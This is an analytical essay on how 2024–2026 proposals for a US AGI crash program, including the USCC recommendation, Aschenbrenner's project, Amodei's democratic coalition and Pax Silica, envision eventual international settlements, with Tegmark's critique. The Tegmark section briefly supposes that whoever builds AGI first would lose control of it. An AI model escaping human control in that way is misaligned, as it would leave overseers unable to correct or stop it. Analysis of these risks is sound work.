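# How 2024–2025 proposals for a US AGI crash program envision eventual international arrangements

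## What is an AGI crash program, and what could an international arrangement look like?

An AGI crash program is a state-funded, top-priority national effort to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible. In November 2024, the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, called for one modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Several writers on AI had argued for something similar earlier that year. Others replied that such a program would bring on the dangers its backers feared. Many people on both sides expect states to reach some agreement eventually, but they disagree about when it would come and how much control the leading country would hand over.

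An AGI crash program is narrower than technological competition with China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dominant view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead. A country can do that without racing to build AGI.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary considerably. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, then added in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AI to match the most competent humans, but only on most cognitive tasks.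 Kannegieter (2024), writing on the legal site Lawfare, requires only the automation of complex knowledge work. These differences would matter in a negotiation, because a treaty that took effect "at AGI" would take effect at a different time under each definition.

By late 2026, AI systems come close to meeting the looser definitions of AGI. Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, meaning that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

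Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as defined in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. Washington has since begun using the word more loosely. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole field "super intelligence", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China set up in September 2026 is therefore about AI in general, and the Chinese government's text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

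The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems already help engineers build AI. Better systems help more, so the next generation arrives sooner and helps more still. Researchers call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues note that it could involve hardware as well as software if AI also improves chips and the factories that make them. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without a collective agreement to slow down. They also report that sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Among 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey, more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI overtook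 humans at most tasks.

### Why a decisive advantage would make states race

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough for complete world domination, as the essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* recounts. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome the nuclear weapons too.

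In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a concrete account of how a lead in software could become a lead of that size. He starts with the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, and the Iraqis had between 20,000 and 50,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead was in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He also expects the advantage to extend to nuclear forces. Better sensors would find an enemy's submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would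 build thousands of interceptors to stop any remaining missiles.

Anyone who believes this will consider racing. If the country that comes second can no longer defend itself, every government, even one with no desire for conquest, has to avoid coming second and must assume that its rivals know this too.

Katzke and Futerman set out the conditions this reasoning depends on. The jump in military capability must be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one with their own projects or intervene before it was complete. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, and governments must understand all this and act rationally to survive. They accept these conditions only for the sake of argument, and doubt that AGI short of superintelligence would meet them, since a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. If they are right, a race to AGI makes military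 sense mainly for those who expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

Some scholars reject the premise that a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others think that spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to strike in a crisis. Likewise, a government that believes a lead would be decisive could race to get one, even if it is wrong.

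 A government that believes in a decisive advantage has a reason to race whether or not the advantage is real.

### Three forms of crash program

The Manhattan Project is the usual analogy, but it covers at least three different designs.

A literal AGI crash program would be a government laboratory in which the state employs the researchers, owns the machines and controls the result. In chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers this possible but does not expect it.

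He expects something closer to a merger of companies under state direction. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" combine (the quotation marks are his), the big cloud companies would join them, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The joint venture would formally be private but would function as a defence project.

The Commission's version relies on large public contracts with private firms, which would get multiyear funding and priority access to scarce supplies. It would not require the firms to merge. The distinction between a merger and a contract is not always clear in practice, and Aschenbrenner compares his own project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

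Whether the government or a contractor owns the program's facilities affects what the government could later offer other states. A government can order its own laboratory to admit inspectors. If a contractor owns the data centers and the model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model), the government needs a law or a contract clause that lets inspectors in. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies make components of nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so even his plan would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction.

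### The range of international arrangements

An international arrangement is any agreement among states to limit, inspect, share the benefits of, or jointly control advanced AI. Seven kinds come up in the debate, which can be ranked roughly by how much control a participating state gives up.

A crisis hotline lets each country warn the other of a serious AI incident while leaving both free to build whatever they like. The United States and China agreed on such a channel in September 2026, and in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments were setting it up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

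States might go a little further and agree on shared safety rules, such as testing advanced models before release or keeping humans in charge of certain decisions. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices on both, but that falls well short of setting rules. Even if the rules were binding, each government would police its own companies, so it would slow down somewhat but give up very little authority.

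Under allied pooling, friendly states combine their researchers, chips and money. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The consent clause is the largest concession, because it gives an ally a veto over using the weapon.

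States that make or sell advanced AI chips could agree to deny them to others. They would give up sales and some freedom in trade policy, but the heavier burden would fall on countries outside the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track chips and stop smuggling to terrorists and other rogue actors, an aim that Washington and Beijing could share. But China has no reason to help enforce export controls against itself.

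Mutual inspection requires a state to let a rival or a neutral body look inside its program. Hendrycks and colleagues propose transparency into data centers. Katzke and Futerman want states to promise not to build superintelligence at all, supported by verification, which means ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Both plans require a state to give up secrecy, and the second also requires it to give up the program.

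In joint development, states build the most advanced systems in a single shared project and close their national ones. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for this and for a worldwide moratorium. No member would have a lead of its own to fall back on unless it left and restarted its national project.

A common authority would have power over its member states. It could license or forbid projects, inspect them, and perhaps own the most powerful systems. A member might have to obey a decision it voted against.

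The ordering is rough because the same arrangement can require some states to give up much more than others. Aschenbrenner would offer countries in the wider world the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. Countries that accept would renounce their own superintelligence projects, while the United States and its allies would keep theirs. This involves very little handover by the leading country. A handover here is the step at which a state that controls advanced AI gives up part of that control to other states or to a common body.

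### The main texts

Katzke and Futerman count Aschenbrenner, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei among the advocates of a US-led effort. The main texts on both sides of the debate appeared within little more than a year.

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*. Prepare for a US government project to build superintelligence with democratic allies, and offer terms to everyone else from a position of strength.
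- July 2024: Cullen O'Keefe, *Chips for Peace*. Show how the United States and its allies can lead on safe and beneficial AI.
- July 2024: Sam Altman, *Who will control the future of AI?* Make a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Give a coalition of democracies military superiority through AI, and share the benefits with countries that support it.
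- November 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *2024 Report to Congress*. Have Congress fund a race to AGI.
- December 2024: Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*. Persuade states that the assumptions behind a race are reasons to cooperate.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Deter bids for AI dominance through the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
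- By May 2025: Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Work out how to set up a national project and secure it against Chinese espionage and sabotage.
- July 2025: Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*. Make the case for cooperation and deterrence in place of a race.
- 2025: Jim Mitre and colleagues, a collection of essays for the RAND Corporation. Examine what an AI race would do to international security.

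### Five questions for every proposal

These texts differ in length, purpose and candour, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who is admitted? An arrangement for allies leaves the rivalry with China where it was. One that includes China has to work between governments that distrust each other.
2. What triggers the handover? It could be a date, a measured capability, an accident, or the moment at which one side has plainly won. A trigger that names AGI invites a quarrel over definitions, and the country in the lead will have the best view of its own systems.
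3. Who verifies? AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues warn. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.
4. What does the leader give up? New medicines are cheap to share. Model weights, chips and the right to train a larger system are the lead itself.
5. Who decides afterwards? The leader makes its promises before it has won and would have to keep them once it has the power, and perhaps the motive, to break them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Votes and vetoes on paper don't solve it unless something makes the strongest member respect them.

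## What did the US–China Commission recommend, and what did it leave out?

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, one of the commissioners, says in the ChinaTalk podcast interview *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved closer trade but wanted a body to keep tabs on both China and the executive branch. The Commission's mandate is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what the economic relationship with China means for national security. It has a research staff and twelve members appointed by the party leaders in Congress. It usually holds six hearings a year and then publishes a report of about 800 pages. It can't fund a program or order anyone to start one.

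All twelve members voted in November 2024 to approve that year's report, which made 32 recommendations. The AGI program came first among the ten that the Commission considered most important. Because the vote was on the whole report, we can infer that no member disliked the AGI item enough to oppose the rest, but we learn little about how many were enthusiastic about it.

### The recommendation, clause by clause

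In a recommendation of two sentences and two bullet points, the Commission asks Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Pentagon talks about "acquiring a capability" when it buys a weapon system, and that kind of program ends once the buyer has the weapon. But the goal in the first bullet point is "U.S. AGI leadership", which has no end point because a country has to keep working to stay ahead.

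The two goals have different consequences for a later settlement. Once the US has acquired AGI, somebody has to ask what to do next, but that point need never come if the goal is to lead, because there is always a better model to build. Even the goal of acquiring AGI is hard to define, because the Commission's definition of AGI sets two different thresholds.

In its first bullet point, the Commission called for "broad" multiyear authority for contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress mostly appropriates funds a year at a time, and a federal agency generally may not promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated. Multiyear contracting is an exception that the Pentagon uses for warships and aircraft. The agency signs for several years of work at once, and if Congress later stops paying, the contractor can collect a cancellation charge. A data center builder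 has good reason to want such a contract, since it must commit to land, power and chips long before the government pays for the finished product. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out that the Commission gave no specific funding plan.

The Commission also attached no conditions to the money. The contracts could have required safety tests before a company trained a larger model, or given inspectors access. Such terms would be harder to add later, once the companies have built the data centers and the government depends on them.

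In its second bullet point, the Commission recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". This rating comes from the rules that carry out the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government put its orders for industrial goods ahead of other customers' orders. Orders for approved programs are rated either DO or DX. If a supplier can't fill every order on time, DO orders go ahead of ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders go ahead of both. The supplier generally can't refuse a rated order because another customer pays better. It also has to put the same rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, so the priority applies all the way down the supply chain.

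If a maker of electrical transformers had a two-year waiting list, a DX rating would put a data center at the front instead of the end, ahead of even military programs with only a DO rating. Because this delays everyone else, the Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs of the highest national priority. In 2007 it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq. The Manhattan Project had a wartime equivalent, the AAA rating, so the Commission's analogy is quite exact on this point.

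The rating would have limited power for AI. The "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include nearly anything from chips to cooling pumps, and one DX order doesn't outrank another, so each additional DX order makes the rating less useful. The rating also has no legal force over foreign companies. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and the secretary of defense can't order it to serve an American project first. The United States and several allies have agreed to help each other with priority orders, but foreign firms take part voluntarily. A crash program like the one the Commission proposed would therefore have needed foreign help from the beginning.

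The Commission's recommendation ends with the supply of parts. It includes no role for allies, no safety conditions, no proposal to talk to China, and no plan for the technology once the United States has it. Aschenbrenner wanted to move just as fast, but he had a plan for what to offer allies and then everyone else.

### Allies in the rest of the report

It is odd that the AGI recommendation omits allies, because they feature often in the 2024 report. In its introduction, the Commission complained that countries were responding to China's trade practices without coordination, and called for a US-led coalition to align trade and investment policies.

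The Commission did include allies in a technology program when it wanted to, as its quantum recommendations on the next two pages show. The AGI program appears again in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, alongside a recommendation that the government develop and commercialise quantum technology "unilaterally or with key international partners". The White House science office would also draw up a plan for the quantum supply chain, so that the United States would lead "along with key allies and partners".

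The Commission may have thought that the United States needed less help with AI. In the same chapter, it judged that the United States led the world in AI models and total computing power. But it credited the lead in advanced chips, which an AGI program would run on, to "the United States and like-minded countries." That assessment gave the Commission a reason to mention partners.

The report also uses the phrase "international arrangements" in a recommendation on export controls. The Commission wanted the president to set up a task force from several departments, under the national security advisor, to find ways to limit China's access to advanced technologies that threaten US security. The task force could recommend "new authorities, institutions, or international arrangements". A senior official would seek other countries' support for US controls.

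These would be arrangements among suppliers to keep technology from China. They might well slow China down, but they would give Beijing no reason to limit its own program and no way to check what Washington was doing. The quantum wording has the same limit, because it aims to work with partners to lead without advancing "Chinese capabilities and development". If the Commission had copied that language into the AGI recommendation, it would have proposed an allied program, which is a real difference, but still no path to an agreement with China.

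### How good was the evidence?

The Commission based its case for speed on the argument, made in its technology chapter, that whichever country gains a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, above all where there is a first-mover advantage. The chapter draws on expert consultations, open sources and a February 2024 hearing on "Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National ...". The Commission concluded that China was making rapid progress in AI but having "mixed success" in the parts that matter most. It found that China was behind in chips and models, and that each country had some advantages in data.

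Those findings describe a country that is ahead and wants to stay ahead. They don't obviously describe an emergency, and some of the chapter weakens the case for a crash program. The Commission criticized China's state-directed innovation system for the inefficiencies of central planning, then recommended a large state-directed program for the United States. It also recalled Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, despite the 19-year lead the United States had from the Manhattan Project.

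Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged the evidence for this claim on the day the report came out. He searched its 793 pages and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. If he is right, the report's analysis never mentions AGI by name, even if witnesses discussed it at the February hearing, and the report doesn't discuss AGI's safety or international control outside those passages, at least in those terms.

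Lovely then looked at Chinese policy himself. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan. He thought this was an ordinary industrial target, far too small for a government that expected AGI to transform the economy. He compared the Commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it actually had four and the United States had dozens.

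He also listed technical mistakes. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes are embarrassing in a report that recommends a national AI program, but I wouldn't put much weight on them, since the Commission could confuse product names and still be right about how AGI would affect the balance of power.

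The charge of missing evidence is much more serious. A reader objected that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed nearly everyone's expectations. Lovely agreed that it wasn't the best guide. His better argument was that a commission whose job is to study China had produced no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, which is itself some evidence that there was no race. Leland Miller, another commissioner, told ChinaTalk that the staff often push back on claims they think lack evidence. By that standard, Helberg's claim needed a source. He might have had a secret one, since the Commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, but readers of the public report couldn't know.

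Later testimony supports Lovely. In April 2026, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that achieving AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. He described a broad effort covering chips, computing infrastructure, models and applications. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, and DeepSeek has said so openly, so the government's goals don't determine what the country will build.

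A backer of the Commission could answer that if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, the United States should want to be first whether or not anyone else is trying. That's a fair reply, but the argument that there is no time to negotiate depends on a rival being close behind. If China isn't racing, the United States has more time to bring in allies, set safety conditions and sound out Beijing. It also has more to lose by starting a race that China would then join.

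### Was it the Commission's job to plan a settlement?

One could defend the silence on different grounds. Congress created the Commission to monitor China and warn about what it saw, while the State Department and the White House design treaties. The recommendation was also only a first step, and lawmakers who liked it could have added allies, safety conditions and a plan for later talks when they wrote the bill.

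I think the Commission's mandate is more convincing as an explanation for the omission than as a justification. The mandate covers the security implications of an economic relationship, and a national program to build AGI is about as far from that as a treaty would be. The Commission was also willing to design institutions when it cared about the subject, as it did with the export-control task force. And Miller told ChinaTalk that the Commission's role is to look at concerns "on the horizon" while the rest of Washington deals with today's. That role fits the question of what the United States should do with AGI once it has it.

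Given that defence, the Commission's silence on international control of AGI doesn't show that the commissioners opposed it, or that they had thought about it and decided it was impossible. They may not have considered it.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress often ignores the Commission. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg made this point about the 2024 recommendations in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, but thought the incoming Trump administration might take up some of the trade measures. Kuiken is prouder of the Commission's record, and told ChinaTalk that ideas such as screening American investment in China had come from the Commission or members of Congress.

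The Commission's priorities shifted a year later. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) went to lawmakers in November 2025 with 28 recommendations. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a single agency for economic statecraft, which would bring together the offices that handle export controls and sanctions. The Commission again called for a big national technology program, this time for quantum, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). One of the key recommendations is classified, so the public list can't settle whether the Commission returned to AGI that year.

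On AI, the Commission concentrated on chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, it wanted tracking technology in advanced chips to catch smuggling. It also wanted a licence exception that would let customers in countries such as China rent powerful AI computing through the cloud instead of getting the chips. Unlike a ban, this would give Chinese customers access that Washington could later withdraw. But the Commission proposed it as an export rule and did not make it conditional on any Chinese promise.

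In March 2026 the Commission's researchers gave a reason to doubt that a crash program could settle the competition with China by reaching AGI first. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about China's use of open AI models in manufacturing. Open models need less computing power to deploy, and factories that use them generate data that nobody else has. So even successful controls on training chips might not stop China from gaining an advantage in its physical economy.

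USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's efforts to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's Mandarin-language account of the 30 recommendations mentions no AGI program, and the AI measures it describes are restrictions. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, would need an independent security review and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

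The Commission still believed that the United States was ahead of China in computing, mainly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). It was no more favourable to diplomacy than before. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, quotes its judgement that Beijing kept up cyber operations and AI-assisted influence campaigns against the United States even as it managed relations with Washington. Keeping chips from China neither requires a crash program nor leads to joint rules.

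### The Genesis Mission and the White House accord

The closest thing to a government AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, so that researchers can train scientific models and have AI agents test hypotheses and run experiments.

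The Genesis Mission resembles a crash program in its rhetoric and in its use of government laboratories. The Department of Energy, which runs it, also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI, and the executive order that created it doesn't make AGI a goal. An executive order also can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress provides. The Commission, by contrast, had asked Congress for a funded program with first claim on industrial supplies.

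The accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI resembles a crash program even less. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States was the only government to sign. Washington had announced its talks with Beijing four days earlier, but the accord gives China no way to check whether the six companies keep their word.

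## How would a lead held by the United States and its allies become a wider settlement?

The Commission had no plan for what the United States should do with AGI after getting it. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei each published such a plan in 2024. Both wanted democracies to take the lead in AI first, then win over other countries by sharing its benefits, and finally get China to accept terms. They disagreed about who should build the AI and what China would have to accept.

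### Aschenbrenner's route from a national project to a settlement

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner presents his government project mainly as a forecast. He expects Washington to take charge in 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American labs could also trigger it. He compares the shift to early 2020, when the US went within weeks from New York's mayor dismissing Covid to a national shutdown and trillions of dollars of spending. He expects an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

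He gives several reasons for putting the government in charge, and some of them affect the later settlement. He doubts that a private company could protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and if China stole them, the United States and its allies would have no lead left to bargain with. He also thinks a single project could decide to slow down at a dangerous moment, but doubts that competing companies could do so together. And he doesn't want a chief executive commanding what he considers a military weapon. Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

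The first group of allies would join the project itself, on the model of the Quebec Agreement. Aschenbrenner wants Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their role in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democracies for their industry. Together they would have more talent and could control the whole supply chain. He also thinks the allies would provide "helpful checks and balances" on how the coalition used superintelligence.

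It's unclear how strong those checks would be. Aschenbrenner wants the project to use every AI chip it can find and to build its giant data centers in the United States. The allies might have a formal veto while all the machines were in another country. They could threaten to withhold parts and equipment, but that threat would be much weaker once the data centers were running. He also doesn't name Taiwan among the allies, although he compares its importance to what Berlin's would have been in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been there.

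His offer of peaceful benefits to the wider world would be open to non-democracies. He models it on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. Countries that accepted would renounce their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about how they deployed AI, and accept limits on uses that could be civilian or military. He hopes this would give them less reason to start an arms race.

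In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make China an offer once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win". The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AGI, in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. He thinks China would accept because it would know it had lost. He also wants the offer to be attractive enough to prevent a last-ditch attack on Western projects.

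Aschenbrenner considers a treaty before superintelligence "fanciful" because breaking it would be too easy. The superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained very little. If both had agreed to keep none, 50 secret warheads could have decided a war. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty before superintelligence would have the same weakness as an agreement to keep no warheads, since a few months of secret work could give the cheat a decisive advantage. A government that took AI's dangers seriously enough to want a treaty would also understand how much it could gain by breaking one.

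The same reasoning explains why Aschenbrenner expects his later settlement to hold. A China that was years behind couldn't overtake the United States with a few months of cheating. But the settlement would be stable only while the United States stayed far ahead, so the United States could never safely give up its lead. Aschenbrenner accepts this fairly openly, since he expects American military power to back the rules, as he thinks it did for nuclear weapons. Under his settlement, the United States would share a great deal without handing over its lead.

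### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and mental health, but it briefly describes a plan he calls an "entente." A coalition of democracies would first seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

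The coalition would then use its AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei calls these the stick and the carrot, and he too compares the offer to Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, and they would eventually do better by taking the same bargain. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes its terms as "give up competing with democracies" in order to receive the benefits "and not fight a superior foe".

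Amodei wants a coalition lead, which doesn't require a state-run project. Private companies could keep building the models while governments controlled exports, organised defence and negotiated with other countries. That would be much easier to start than a merger of the leading laboratories. But nobody would be in charge of the lead, so if the coalition wanted to slow down for safety, or offer China a slowdown as part of a deal, it would first have to get its own companies to agree.

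Amodei filled in many of the details in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and help defend one another by sharing intelligence and jointly producing cyberdefences and drones. They might also harmonise medicine approvals so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner.

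The plan's entry condition, which matters a great deal for China, is that members reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, such as oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures. Established democracies would join first, followed by countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would still be in the best position to contain the regimes left outside. He wants each country to keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would not become a common authority even if everyone joined.

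### The two plans step by step

| Step | Situational Awareness | Amodei, 2024 and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the AI | A US-led project joining government, labs and cloud companies | Private companies could continue to |
| First members | Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other core democracies | Democracies with shared values |
| What they share | Talent, computing power, industry, possibly a veto over use | Chips, chipmaking equipment, defence, safety rules |
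| Next members | A broad group, including non-democracies | Any country willing to meet the standards |
| What those members give up | Their own superintelligence projects and some dual-use applications | AI-powered repression and chip sales to adversaries |
| When China gets terms | When the US is clearly going to win | When isolation has made competing a bad choice |
| What China gets | Noninterference and peaceful benefits | The same bargain as other countries |

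Aschenbrenner's plan would expand from allies to all countries in two steps, first through the benefit-sharing offer and then through the deal for China. Amodei's coalition would grow country by country, with China joining last, and there would be no single date on which it stopped being an alliance.

China might find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept than Amodei's, because Aschenbrenner would leave the Communist Party alone, while Amodei would require it to give up tools it might consider essential to staying in power. But noninterference is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's reasons for racing. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to rule forever. If the United States shared the benefits and promised not to interfere, it might help bring about the permanent dictatorship he wants to prevent. He could answer that China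 would get medicines and cheap energy instead of the AI itself, but China would still have whatever AI it had already built, and he doesn't explain which domestic uses the deal would forbid.

Amodei's proposal avoids that problem but has another. Members would share chips freely, so China could join, get the hardware it needed to catch up, and leave once it had enough. The coalition could withhold the best chips from late joiners, but then China would get a worse deal than earlier members.

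Amodei's plan needs a lot of time. China's negotiations over tariffs and market access took 15 years, from its 1986 application to join the world trading system to its 2001 entry into the World Trade Organization. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the time Congress takes to act. A worldwide coalition would move more slowly than Congress. Aschenbrenner's offer is at least quick enough for the technology, because it needs one decision in Washington and one in Beijing.

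### Pax Silica

The closest thing to Amodei's coalition so far is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the former commissioner who had said China was racing towards AGI, led it as an under secretary of state. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed the founding declaration with the United States. Two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, joined in January 2026.

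Its members promised to cooperate on the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centers, and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration isn't legally binding. It doesn't pool researchers or model weights, or give anyone a veto over how the United States uses AI, so it is much closer to the first item on Amodei's list than to Aschenbrenner's inner alliance. It also lacks his entry condition about repression. The Gulf states' money and energy may have mattered more than how they are governed.

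Amodei's plan also depends on denying chips to China, which the United States has not done consistently. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Allies have less reason to turn down Chinese orders if the United States accepts them.

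### Tegmark and other critics

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, published within weeks of Amodei's essay. He argued that the strategy was against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, mainly because engineers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, the country that built AGI first would lose control of it, and a lead over China wouldn't help. He also argued that an American race would push China into racing, and that both sides would cut corners.

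Tegmark instead wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards for its own companies. Neither government would have to trust the other at first, because each would have its own reasons to stop its companies from building something uncontrollable. The two could later press other countries to do the same. This reverses Amodei's order, since the two rivals would act first and other countries would follow.

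The disagreement depends mostly on how hard control is. A lead could be very valuable if it provided the year or two of careful work needed to solve the problem, but no realistic lead would be long enough if that work would take decades. Tegmark's alternative also requires both governments to believe in the danger, and in 2024 there was little sign that either did. Tegmark later complained that people in the "race to superintelligence safely" camp start from the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own side should build it.

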